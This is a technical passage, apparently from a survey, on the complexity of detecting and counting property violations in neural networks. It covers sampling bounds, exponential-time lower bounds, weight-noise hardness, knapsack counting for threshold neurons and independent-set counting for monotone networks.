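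the sum of (2ʳ − 1)^|S| over all sets S of variables that can be false together.

For the single clause (a or b) and r = 2, the possible sets are the empty set, {a} and {b}, which give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 solutions. For large r, the largest sets dominate the sum. With 100 original variables, there are at least (2ʳ − 1)²⁰ solutions if the largest set has 20 variables, and at most 2¹⁰⁰ × (2ʳ − 1)¹⁹ if it has 19. With r = 200 copies of each variable, the first number is about 2¹⁰⁰ times the second, so even a very rough estimate of the number of solutions is enough to determine the size of the largest set.

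The exponent N¹⁻ᵋ comes from the number of copies, r. For example, with n original variables and r = n⁹, there are N = n¹⁰ variables and the factor is roughly 2 to the power N⁰·⁹/2. Setting r to a higher power of n brings the exponent of N closer to 1. The planted violation gives a larger factor for general networks, but the copying argument applies to formulas without planted solutions.

### What random sampling can establish

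Random sampling avoids these obstacles by aiming for additive error. We draw s independent inputs from the domain, run the network on each, and report the share that are violations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, states that this share differs from the true rate by η or more with probability at most

2 × e^(−2sη²).

If we want the error to stay below η with a failure probability of at most δ, it is therefore enough to take

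s = ln(2/δ) / (2η²)

samples. For an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence, this is 5.298/0.0002, or about 26,500. The formula contains neither the number of inputs nor the number of neurons, so the same number of samples is enough for a network of any size. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when violations are rare because it allows for the variance of a rate near one half. If the samples contain no violations, a direct calculation gives a much tighter bound. When the true rate is μ, the probability that s samples contain no violation is (1 − μ)ˢ, or about e^(−sμ), which falls to 5% when sμ is about 3. So if s samples contain no violation, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/s. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For example, three billion samples without a violation support a rate below one in a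 billion, while Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ samples for the same conclusion.

When no sampled input violates the property, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the violation rate but not a relative-error estimate. For example, we would expect three billion samples to contain no violations whether the network has none at all or has a violation rate of one in a trillion.

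The relative error in estimating a small violation rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of violations found. To get within 10% at 99% confidence, we have to keep running the network until we find about 660 violations, however rare they are. The last column of the table below assumes a million network runs per second.

| True rate | Samples to see one violation (95%) | Samples for 10% relative error (99%) | Time for the relative estimate |
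|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 66,000 | under a second |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 660 million | 11 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 660 billion | 8 days |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 660 trillion | 21 years |

Sampling is easy to spread over many machines, so estimating a violation rate μ of one in a billion is feasible for a small network. The number of samples needed still grows in proportion to 1/μ.

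### Can reading the weights beat sampling?

Any method that only runs the network needs a number of runs that grows at least in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the share of inputs that violate the property. Suppose the violations are placed at random. Until a run finds one, every result is "safe", so earlier results don't help in choosing the next input. Each run has probability μ of finding a violation, so s runs find one with probability at most sμ. Finding one at least half the time therefore takes at least 1/(2μ) runs, however we choose the inputs.

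A verifier, however, can also read the weights. In the analogous case of formulas, reading the clauses does help. Thurley's *An Approximation Algorithm for #k-SAT* gives what he believes is the first algorithm that, for k ≥ 3, estimates the number of solutions of a formula with at most k literals per clause much faster than the best exact methods. Schmitt and Wanka's *Exploiting Independent Subformulas* improves on it with an algorithm whose running time, for n variables and relative error ε, grows like 1.51426ⁿ/ε² for three literals per clause and 1.60816ⁿ/ε² for four.

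If there is only one solution, sampling needs about 2ⁿ runs. For 100 variables this is about 10³⁰, compared with about 10¹⁸ for Schmitt and Wanka's algorithm on clauses of three literals. In terms of the rate μ = 1/2ⁿ, sampling takes time 1/μ, while their algorithm takes about (1/μ)⁰·⁶⁰ for clauses of three literals and (1/μ)⁰·⁶⁹ for clauses of four. So reading the clauses lowers the exponent, but by less as the clauses get longer.

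### Derivation: how the cost grows as the rate falls

NP-hardness alone does not tell us how low the exponent can go. If P and NP differ, 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it could still have one whose time grows like 2 to the power √n, which would be far faster than any algorithm known today. Two stronger hypotheses, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formulated around 2000, address the exponent directly:

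- The **exponential time hypothesis** (ETH) states that there is some constant a > 0 for which no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2ᵃⁿ.
- The **strong exponential time hypothesis** (SETH) concerns formulas with longer clauses. It states that for every a below 1, there is a clause length k for which no algorithm solves the satisfiability problem in time 2ᵃⁿ.

ETH and SETH are both unproven. ETH is widely accepted, but theorists are more divided about SETH. The argument below applies to randomised algorithms, so it relies on the randomised versions of these hypotheses.

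Suppose there were a detector that takes a network and a number μ, where the violation rate is guaranteed to be either 0 or at least μ. The detector would correctly decide which is the case with probability at least 2/3, and would run in time (1/μ)ᶜ times a polynomial in the network's size.

1. Take a 3-CNF formula with n variables and build the network that checks it. With n binary inputs, its violation rate is either 0 or at least 1/2ⁿ.
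2. Run the detector with μ = 1/2ⁿ. It decides whether the formula has a solution in time 2ᶜⁿ, multiplied by a polynomial.
3. If such detectors existed for every c above 0, they would contradict ETH.

Under ETH, detecting violations of rate μ therefore takes time at least (1/μ)ᶜ in the worst case, for some constant c above 0. For SETH, we use formulas with longer clauses, which the clause gadget from *Reluplex* also handles. A detector that ran in time (1/μ)ᶜ for any fixed c below 1 would solve satisfiability for every clause length in time 2ᶜⁿ times a polynomial, which SETH rules out. Sampling achieves c = 1, so under SETH no method can improve on its exponent for all networks.

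If violations become a thousand times rarer, the work grows by a factor of 1,000 when c = 1 but only by a factor of about 32 when c = ½.

The bound depends on μ and not on the number of inputs, since we can add free inputs to a formula's network without changing its violation rate. For networks with N inputs, sampling can detect rates of 1/N³ in polynomial time. Detecting rates as small as 2 to the power −√N is NP-hard, because a formula with √N variables fits into such a network. For rates in between, such as 1 in N^(log₂ N), which is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ for N = 1,024, sampling takes more than polynomial time. NP-hardness would still be very surprising at these rates, because every problem in NP would then have an algorithm roughly as fast as sampling. ETH gives a lower bound of N to the power c × log₂ N on the time needed to detect them.

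None of this sets a minimum amount of computation for any particular violation rate. A rate of one in a billion corresponds to a formula with only about 30 variables, which a modern solver handles in a fraction of a second. So whether reading a given network's weights takes less computation than drawing three billion samples is an empirical question.

The time needed to detect violations is closely related to the time needed to estimate their number. In *The Relative Exponential Time Complexity of Approximate Counting Satisfying Assignments*, Traxler (2012) reduces approximate counting for formulas to deciding satisfiability without increasing the number of variables. A faster satisfiability algorithm would therefore also make approximate counting faster.

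### Are the hard networks contrived?

The networks in these proofs check logical formulas, and nobody would train or deploy one for that purpose. Counting violations may be much easier for networks trained on data. NPAQ's success on trained binarized networks is some evidence for this, though those networks were small.

An untrustworthy supplier may also build a worst-case network deliberately. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* discusses a result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who showed how to plant a backdoor so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one. An efficient estimator of violation rates therefore could not give systematically different results for the two kinds of network, because those results could be used to distinguish them. This concerns one particular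 construction, but it shows that a hard network can look like an ordinary one.

Another version of the objection is that the hard cases may depend on exact coincidences that a little random noise would destroy. The formula networks use weights such as exactly 1 and exactly ½, while training produces numbers with no such pattern. *Smoothed analysis* makes this idea precise. An adversary chooses the worst possible input to an algorithm, and we measure the average running time over small random disturbances to that input. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice, although contrived examples make it very slow.

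Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, applies this test to neural networks. He adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, limits the results to the range from −2 to 2, and rounds them to a fine grid. A verifier must then decide, without error, whether any input makes the output exceed a threshold. He proves that, unless NP is contained in BPP (which would also imply NP = RP), no verifier can do this for every starting network in expected time polynomial in the network's size, the number of bits per weight and the inverse of the noise level. The result holds even when the network has one hidden layer with at most three inputs per hidden neuron and the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

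### Making the hardness survive noise

Most hardness proofs would fail this test. In the network that rounds its inputs, for example, the highest outputs for a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula may differ by only 1. As the formula grows, this difference stays the same, while the combined effect of noise on thousands of weights increases.

Soltanalian therefore starts from formulas with a larger gap. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that are satisfiable from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied. Soltanalian translates these formulas into networks with four ReLU neurons per clause. With a, b and c as the values of the clause's literals, the clause contributes

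⅔ × [max(0, a − ½) + max(0, b − ½) + max(0, c − ½)] − max(0, (a + b + c)/3 − ⅓).

On binary inputs this is ⅓ if the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. One true literal gives ⅔ × ½ − 0 = ⅓, and three give ⅔ × 3/2 − ⅔ = ⅓. If all three literals equal ½, the value is −⅙, so the half-true inputs that caused errors in the *Reluplex* translation now lower the output. Soltanalian proves that rounding any real input to 0s and 1s never lowers the total, so the largest output is exactly one third of the maximum number of clauses an assignment can satisfy.

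For a formula with 6,000 clauses, the maximum is 2,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1,800 otherwise. With the threshold at 1,900, noise can only change the correct answer if it moves the output by at least 100 somewhere. Soltanalian bounds how much each weight can affect the output and adds up these bounds as if all the errors pushed in the same direction. The expected total is then at most about 54. The margin and this total both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, m, and the probability that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). With 64 clauses, the smallest number in the proof, this probability is below 0.04%.

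Soltanalian's numerical experiments illustrate the effect of the gap. They use the eight-clause formula that has no solution and a satisfiable formula of the same size. At a noise level of 0.042, the correct answer survived in 69.5% of cases with a single copy, averaged over the two kinds of formula, and in 99.1% with 128 copies side by side. At 0.063, the noise consistently pushed the answer in one direction, and adding copies did not correct it. Soltanalian treats these tests as checks on the mathematics, not as evidence about trained networks. The work is a technical report, and he notes that he made substantial use of large language models to explore the proof and draft the text.

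*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* contrasts the theorem with its own result on faulty weights. In Soltanalian's model, the weights change randomly once before the verifier receives the resulting network, so the verifier does not have to account for every possible change.

### What noise leaves open for counting

The theorem is about deciding whether violations exist, but part of it extends to estimating their number. In Soltanalian's construction, a satisfiable formula almost always gives a noisy network with at least one violation on binary inputs, and an unsatisfiable one almost always gives a network with none. An estimator with small relative error would distinguish these cases, so no such estimator can run in expected polynomial time on every noisy network of this kind unless NP = RP. The violations in the hard cases must also be very rare, because if they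 made up even 1/N³ of the domain of a network with N input variables, random sampling would find them in polynomial time.

The argument does not extend to exact counts. With 6,000 clauses and a threshold of 1,900, an assignment that leaves 299 clauses unsatisfied still gives an output of about 1,900.3 and counts as a violation. The original network's violations therefore include many assignments that are not solutions, and noise can add or remove violations near the threshold. The theorem does not address whether exact counting remains #P-hard after noise.

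The planted violation is not covered either. Its proof depends on a single input whose output differs from that of safe inputs by 1, regardless of the network's size. Soltanalian tested a similar setup, keeping the margin fixed while increasing the number of copies from 1 to 128. The noise level at which his bound still guaranteed the correct answer in half of the cases fell from about 0.001 to less than 0.00001. Large networks with a single violation might therefore be hard only when their weights are exact.

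Even less is known about trained networks. Adding noise to a network that an adversary chose is a poor model of training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit data. Training may leave clear margins between safe and unsafe outputs, or make most neurons stay on or off throughout the domain, and either could make counting easier. Soltanalian's theorem allows for efficient verification in such cases, as well as for networks that are monotone or have a fixed number of inputs. But no general theorem shows whether training produces networks whose small violation rates are easy to estimate.

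## Single threshold neurons and monotone networks

Finding a violation is trivial if the network is a single threshold neuron or is monotone, meaning that its output never falls when an input rises. Counting violations exactly is still #P-complete in both cases. For a single neuron, efficient algorithms can estimate the count to within any chosen relative error, however rare the violations are. For monotone networks, no efficient algorithm can do this unless NP = RP.

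### One neuron and a knapsack

A *threshold neuron*, or perceptron, outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. For example, a neuron might have four binary inputs with weights 3, 5, 6 and 7 and a threshold of 11. If the property is that the neuron outputs 1, the violations are the input combinations whose weighted sum is at most 10.

To find a violation, we set every input with a positive weight to 0 and every input with a negative weight to 1. This gives the lowest possible sum. If even that sum reaches the threshold, the neuron has no violations.

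Counting the violations is the counting version of the *knapsack problem*. We have items of various weights and a bag with a fixed capacity, and we count the selections of items that fit. With weights 3, 5, 6 and 7 and a capacity of 10, the selections that fit are the empty one, the four single items, and the pairs 3 + 5, 3 + 6 and 3 + 7. All other selections weigh at least 11. The neuron therefore has 8 violations among its 16 inputs, a rate of 50%.

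Negative weights and fixed inputs add no difficulty, as Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show. An input with a fixed value contributes a constant, which we can move into the threshold. For the signs, consider a neuron that outputs 1 if

6x₁ − 5x₂ + 3x₃ − 7x₄ ≥ −1.

We replace x₁ by 1 − y₁ and x₃ by 1 − y₃, which swaps the roles of 0 and 1 for these two inputs. The condition becomes 6y₁ + 5x₂ + 3y₃ + 7x₄ ≤ 10. This is the same knapsack as before, so the neuron outputs 1 for 8 of its 16 inputs. The same method works for output 0, so the number of inputs that give each output is a knapsack count.

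(With real-valued inputs, the count becomes the volume that a flat cut leaves on one side of a cube, which calls for other methods.)

### Why the size of the weights matters

Barceló and colleagues prove that counting knapsack solutions is #P-complete, because they could not find a published proof of this well-known result. They start from *subset sum*, the problem of deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to exactly b. This problem is NP-complete, and counting its solutions is #P-complete. The number of selections that weigh exactly b is the number that weigh at most b minus the number that weigh at most b − 1. In the example, 8 selections weigh at most 10 and 7 weigh at most 9, so exactly one weighs 10, namely 3 + 7. With an oracle for knapsack counts, one can therefore count the solutions to any subset-sum problem using two queries and one subtraction.

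This reduction is not parsimonious because it uses subtraction. For the same reason, it does not prove that estimation is hard, since estimates of two large counts cannot show that they differ by 1.

The proof also needs weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, *dynamic programming* gives the exact count, by solving a series of smaller problems and storing the answers in a table. Let F(r, s) be the number of selections from the first r items that weigh at most s. Each such selection either omits item r or includes it, so

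F(r, s) = F(r − 1, s) + F(r − 1, s − wᵣ),

where wᵣ is the weight of item r and the last term is 0 if s is below wᵣ. The columns below show values of s:

| Items | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
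| 3, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The last entry is 6 + 2 = 8, because six selections leave out the item of weight 7 and two include it, either alone or with the item of weight 3.

The table has one row per input and one column for each possible sum up to the capacity. With 100 inputs and weights of at most 1,000, it has at most about 10 million entries. With 100-bit weights, it can need more than 10³⁰ columns. The algorithm is therefore *pseudo-polynomial*, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in their length in bits.

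For large weights, splitting the inputs into two halves is faster than trying every combination of inputs. Items 3 and 5 give the sums 0, 3, 5 and 8, and items 6 and 7 give 0, 6, 7 and 13. For each sum in the second list, we count the sums in the first list that still fit, which gives 4 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 8. If we sort the lists, the time grows roughly like 2 to the power n/2 for n inputs, which is still about 10¹⁵ steps for 100 inputs.

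Rounding the weights of a trained neuron may therefore be worthwhile. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) does this for single neurons that distinguish handwritten digits in 256-pixel images. It converts each rounded neuron into a decision diagram and compares the neuron's accuracy and the diagram's size for different numbers of digits kept in each weight. The conversion takes polynomial time for any fixed number of digits per weight. The diagram gives exact counts for the rounded neuron, which may classify some inputs differently from the original.

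### Estimating the count by rounding and sampling

Rounding can also lead to a reliable estimate of the count for the original weights. *Approximate Counting by Dynamic Programming* (Dyer, 2003) gives an FPRAS that uses a rounded problem only as an intermediate step and then corrects for the error. Suppose there are n items and the capacity is b. Items heavier than b never fit, so we leave them out.

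1. **Round the weights.** Measure every weight in units of b/n² and round it down to a whole number. The capacity is now n² units.
2. **Count the rounded problem.** The dynamic programming table has n rows and about n² columns, so this takes about n³ steps, however many digits the original weights have.
3. **Sample.** Use the table to draw random selections that fit after rounding.
4. **Correct.** Check each sample against the original weights, and multiply the rounded count by the share of samples that fit.

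With weights 301, 499, 502 and 703 and a capacity of 1,000, one unit is 1,000/16 = 62.5. Rounding down to whole units gives weights of 4, 7, 8 and 11 and a capacity of 16, which shrinks the table from 1,001 columns to 17. Seven selections fit with the original weights, and nine fit after rounding. The extra two are 499 + 502 = 1,001 and 301 + 703 = 1,004, which both weigh 15 units after rounding.

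Rounding down never makes a selection heavier, so every true solution is also a solution of the rounded problem. The method works because the rounded count is never more than n + 1 times the true count. If a selection fits only after rounding, its true weight is below n² + n units, because each item loses less than one unit. It must contain an item heavier than n units, because n items of at most n units each would fit. Removing that item leaves less than n² units, which is a true solution. At most n larger selections can yield the same true solution this way, so there are at most n false solutions for each true one.

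The sampling step works backwards through the table. In the example, seven of the nine rounded solutions omit the last item and two include it, so we omit it with probability 7/9. We then continue with the remaining items and capacity. Each of the nine solutions is equally likely to be drawn, and on average seven out of nine samples also fit with the original weights. Multiplying 9 by the observed share of samples that fit gives an estimate close to 7.

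On average, at least one sample in n + 1 is a true solution, so about n/ε² samples are enough for a relative error of ε. With 100 inputs, an error of 10% at 99% confidence requires at most about 67,000 samples. Drawing each sample takes 100 steps, and the table has a million entries, so a laptop can do the calculation in seconds.

If only selections of three or fewer of the 100 items fit, the violation rate is about one in 10²⁵, far too low for plain sampling to estimate. Dyer samples from a much smaller set in which true solutions make up at least 1/101. Even without sampling, dividing the rounded count by √(n + 1) gives an estimate within a factor of √(n + 1) of the true count, or about 10 for 100 inputs.

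### Random walks and deterministic schemes

The first FPRAS for this problem, by Morris and Sinclair, used a random walk that starts from any selection that fits. At each step, the walk either stays where it is or picks a random item, adding it if it is absent or removing it if it is present, unless the result would be too heavy. Morris and Sinclair proved that after polynomially many steps, the walk is almost equally likely to be at any selection that fits.

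Random solutions are enough to estimate the count. In the first example, 1/2 of the eight solutions omit the item of weight 3. Of those, 3/4 also omit the item of weight 5, 2/3 of the remainder omit the item of weight 6, and 1/2 of what is left omit the item of weight 7. The product ½ × ¾ × ⅔ × ½ = 1/8 is the probability that a random solution is the empty selection, so there are eight solutions. The algorithm estimates each share from samples, always following the more common choice between including and omitting the item so that no share is tiny.

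Two papers removed the need for randomness in approximating the number of knapsack solutions. *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (2010) cites only two earlier deterministic schemes of this kind for #P-complete problems. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs* (2010) proves the same result by a different method.

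As Jin, Park and Saha (2026) explain in *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack*, the method in the former swaps the roles of the table's columns and entries. Each column now stands for a number of solutions, and each entry is the smallest capacity that allows at least that many. In the example, seven solutions need a capacity of 9 and eight need a capacity of 10. A table with a column for every number up to 2ⁿ would be far too large, but the numbers can grow by a small factor from one column to the next. With 100 inputs and steps of 0.1%, about 69,000 columns cover the range up to 2¹⁰⁰, and the errors of 100 rows compound to about 10%.

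Later work made the schemes faster. *A Faster FPTAS for #Knapsack* (2018) splits the items into two groups, solves each group separately and combines the results. Jin and colleagues reduce the number of combinations to examine. When all weights are within a factor of two of each other, their algorithm sorts the items by weight and assigns them alternately to the two groups. Almost all solutions then have nearly equal weight in both groups, and the algorithm can ignore the rest because it allows a small relative error. Arbitrary weights require a refined version of the argument.

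| Algorithm | Randomised | Time, ignoring logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and Sinclair, 1999 | yes | slightly above n⁴·⁵ + n²/ε² |
| Dyer, 2003, improved version | yes | n²·⁵ + n²/ε² |
| Deterministic schemes of 2010 | no | n³/ε |
| *A Faster FPTAS for #Knapsack*, 2018 | no | n²·⁵/ε¹·⁵ |
| Feng and Jin, 2025 | yes | n¹·⁵/ε² |
| Jin and colleagues, 2026 | no | n²·⁴/ε¹·⁴ |

The latest deterministic improvement is mainly of theoretical interest. For a fixed ε and 1,000 inputs, lowering the exponent from 2.5 to 2.4 halves the running time, but the logarithmic factors omitted from the table could easily outweigh this gain.

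### Counting with some inputs fixed

Barceló and colleagues study these counts as a way to explain a classifier's decisions. When only some features of an input are known, they call each way of filling in the rest a *completion* and ask how many completions give the output 1. This number is a violation count if the domain is the set of completions and the property forbids the output 1.

They compare threshold neurons with ReLU networks of several layers and with *free binary decision diagrams*, in which no path tests the same input bit twice:

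| Question about the completions | Decision diagram | Threshold neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do all give the same output? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many give 1? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| How many, if all weights are small whole numbers? | not applicable | polynomial | #P-complete |
| About how many, with relative error ε? | polynomial | polynomial | no FPRAS unless NP = RP |

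Barceló and colleagues wanted to test the common claim that linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks. For exact counts, the complexity class does not support this claim, because counting is as hard for one neuron as for a whole network. The claim holds for estimates, and for exact counts when the weights are small. They caution that their measure covers only worst-case computing time, and that interpretability usually also depends on the person who wants the explanation.

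*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) uses the same reduction for the δ-relevant feature sets that Wäldchen and colleagues defined. In the example, the neuron outputs 1 for the input (1, 1, 1, 1), since the sum is 21. If we fix no features and draw all four at random, it outputs 1 with probability 8/16. The empty set is therefore δ-relevant exactly when δ is at most ½. An algorithm that could decide, for every δ, whether the empty set is δ-relevant would give the exact knapsack count by binary search. So finding a smallest δ-relevant set is hard even for a single neuron, and even when the only candidate is the empty set.

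### Two neurons

Adding a second threshold neuron can make it hard both to decide whether a violation exists and to approximate the number of violations. Suppose two neurons have the same binary inputs and weights, and one outputs 1 if the weighted sum is at least b, while the other outputs 1 if it is at most b. If a violation is an input for which both output 1, the violations are the inputs whose weighted sum is exactly b. With weights 3, 5, 6 and 7, there is one violation for b = 10 and none for b = 17. Deciding whether a violation exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so there is no FPRAS for counting violations unless NP = RP.

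An appendix to Dyer's paper proves that estimation remains hard even if we already know one solution. The proof adds an input z with weight −b and requires the weighted sum of all inputs to be exactly 0. If z is 0, every other input must also be 0, since the other weights are positive. If z is 1, the weights of the other selected inputs must sum to exactly b. The count is therefore 1 plus the number of subset-sum solutions. For b = 17 it is 1, and for b = 10 it is 2. An estimate within 30% of the true count would distinguish the two cases.

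Approximate counting is sometimes tractable even with two or more neurons. Dyer's method also handles several constraints of the form "this weighted sum is at most b", as long as no weight is negative. With m constraints, each true solution accounts for at most about nᵐ rounded ones, and the running time grows like n to the power 2m + 1. This is polynomial for any fixed m, but 100 inputs require 10¹⁰ steps with two constraints and 10¹⁴ with three. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs* gives a deterministic version whose exponent grows like m². These schemes can estimate how often several neurons with non-negative weights all output 0. They fail for the subset-sum pair because one constraint sets an upper limit and the other a lower limit, so removing an item to satisfy one may break the other.

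The hardness also depends on the inputs being binary. For real inputs between 0 and 1, some input gives the sum b whenever b lies between 0 and the total weight, so the same question takes one comparison. The hardness is therefore consistent with the earlier result that finding a violation is easy when the number of ReLU neurons is fixed, since that result concerned real inputs.

### Few neurons with small weights

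With small weights, we can count exactly for more than one neuron. The following derivation extends the knapsack table.

Consider a network with n inputs and h neurons in its first hidden layer, where the inputs and that layer's weights are all +1 or −1. The table now tracks the running sums of all h neurons together. We process the inputs one at a time, and each input raises or lowers every sum by 1. For each combination of sums, the table stores how many settings of the inputs processed so far produce it. After the last input, each sum has n + 1 possible values, so there are at most (n + 1)ʰ combinations. The rest of the network depends only on these sums, so we run it once for each combination and add up the stored counts for those that give a violation.

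For example, take four inputs and two neurons, where neuron A has weights +1, +1, +1 and +1 and neuron B has weights +1, +1, −1 and −1. Suppose a violation occurs if A's sum is at least 0 and B's sum is at least 2. The final table contains two combinations that qualify:

| Sum of A | Sum of B | Inputs that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

The network therefore has 3 violations among 16 inputs.

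With 100 inputs and two neurons, the final table has at most 10,201 combinations, and the whole calculation takes about a million additions. With ten neurons, the table could have about 10²⁰ combinations. The later layers can have any number of neurons, because their size affects only the time each run takes. The method also works for ReLU neurons and for other small whole-number weights, although larger weights make the table bigger by allowing more sums.

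The advantage disappears if the number of neurons is not fixed. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether any input of a binarized network gives the output +1 is NP-complete. The proof uses one hidden neuron per clause of a formula, so the first layer grows with the formula. The binarized networks on which Baluta and colleagues tested their counter have far too many hidden neurons for the table.

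### Monotone networks

A network is *monotone* if raising an input never lowers the output. A designer might want this for a credit score, so that a higher income never counts against an applicant. Suppose the domain contains every binary input and the property requires the output to stay below some limit. Then running the network once, on the input with every value at 1, decides whether a violation exists, because no other input gives a higher output.

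We can sometimes recognise a monotone network from the signs of its weights. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a ReLU network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative, or more generally if the weights along every path from an input to the output have a positive product. The networks trained in the paper often fail this test but are still monotone, so the paper uses an optimisation solver to prove monotonicity. The solver took under four seconds for two-layer blocks with 100 neurons in the first layer.

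*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) shows how to turn any circuit of "and" and "or" gates into a monotone network. These circuits include monotone formulas, whose solutions are hard to count.

One such problem is counting the vertex covers of a graph. A *vertex cover* is a set of the graph's points that includes at least one end of every link. The neural network has an input xᵤ for each point u, which is 1 if u is in the set and 0 otherwise. For each link between points u and v, a hidden neuron outputs 1 if xᵤ + xᵥ is at least 1. The output neuron outputs 1 if all hidden neurons do. All weights are 1, so the network is monotone. If the property requires the output to be 0, the violations are exactly the vertex covers.

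A graph of three points, with links from a to b and from b to c, has five vertex covers: {b}, {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. The neural network therefore has 5 violations among 8 inputs. The points left out of a vertex cover form an *independent set*, meaning that no two of them are linked, because a link between them would have neither end in the cover. Every independent set arises in this way, so there are as many independent sets as vertex covers.

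A ReLU network can count independent sets directly. The output

y = the sum of max(0, xᵤ + xᵥ − 1) over all links

is the number of links with both ends in the set. It is 0 for independent sets and at least 1 for all others. If the property requires y to be at least 1, the violations are the independent sets, and the input with every value at 0 is always one of them. The hardness results for independent sets therefore apply even to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no negative weights.

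### Five connections or six

The difficulty of counting independent sets depends on the graph's *maximum degree*, the largest number of links at any point. In the neural network, this is the largest number of hidden neurons that any one input feeds. Sly (2010), in *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold*, proved that no FPRAS exists for graphs of maximum degree 6 or more unless NP = RP. Dyer, Frieze and Jerrum had already proved this for degree 25 or more.

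The argument from a count of zero does not apply here, because a violation always exists. The copying argument for monotone formulas does not require a count of zero, but it puts each variable into many clauses. By contrast, Sly's result holds even when each input feeds only six neurons and each hidden neuron has two inputs.

| Hidden neurons per input | Find a violation | Count exactly | Estimate with relative error |
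|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | easy | polynomial | unnecessary |
| 3 to 5 | easy | #P-hard | deterministic scheme exists |
| 6 or more | easy | #P-hard | no FPRAS unless NP = RP |

If each point has at most two links, the graph is a set of separate chains and rings, and a short recurrence counts the independent sets. For a maximum of 3 to 5 links, Sly credits the deterministic scheme to Weitz. *FPTAS for Counting Monotone CNF* extends that scheme to clauses of any length, so each hidden neuron can test whether at least one of many inputs is 1, as long as each input feeds at most five hidden neurons.

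The boundary comes from statistical physics, where independent sets model gas particles that cannot occupy neighbouring sites. The model gives each independent set of k points the weight λᵏ, so λ = 1 corresponds to ordinary counting. For maximum degree d, the critical value is

λ_c = (d − 1)^(d−1) / (d − 2)^d.

Below this value, the influence of points on each other fades away with distance on an infinite tree in which every point has d neighbours. An algorithm can then estimate the total weight by looking at a limited neighbourhood of each point. Above this value, distant points can still influence each other.

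If each input of the vertex-cover network is independently 0 with probability λ/(1 + λ), the violation rate is the total weight divided by (1 + λ)ⁿ. A relative-error estimate of either quantity therefore gives one for the other.

| Maximum degree d | Critical λ | Critical probability of a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.00 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.69 | 63% |
| 5 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 6 | 0.76 | 43% |

When each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the boundary for efficient estimation falls between degrees 5 and 6. If each input of a degree-6 network is instead 0 with probability 40%, efficient estimation becomes possible. So whether we can efficiently estimate a violation rate may depend on the input distribution, even for the same network and property.

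Sly's proof uses random graphs with two sides and links only between the sides. Above the critical value, a random independent set almost always has clearly more points on one side, so each graph acts as a switch with two positions. Sly starts from the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. He replaces each point with a switch and connects the switches so that linked ones tend to take opposite positions. Most of the total weight then falls on arrangements that solve the division problem. Anyone with an efficient estimator could therefore sample independent sets almost at random and read a solution from the samples. The proof for ordinary counting at degree 6 needed a computer-assisted step.

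### Just above the boundary

Ju, Liu and Yin (2026), in *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition*, examine how quickly the problem becomes hard above the critical value. They study *Glauber dynamics*, a random walk that repeatedly picks a point and decides at random whether to include it, given its neighbours. When λ exceeds the critical value by a small fraction δ, the worst-case number of steps on a graph with n points and fixed maximum degree d is a polynomial in n multiplied by an exponential whose exponent is proportional to nδ²/d. Doubling δ quadruples the exponent. The walk remains efficient as long as δ is at most of the order of √(d log n/n), so on large graphs it becomes inefficient very close to the critical value.

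The result covers only δ below an unspecified constant. Ordinary counting at degree 6 is 31% above the critical value, so it may fall outside that range.

Ju and colleagues also show that other methods are unlikely to be much faster. For a range of distances that shrink as the graph grows, any sampling or counting algorithm that reduced the exponent from nδ²/d to a smaller power of nδ²/d would give a similarly faster algorithm for deciding whether formulas are satisfiable.

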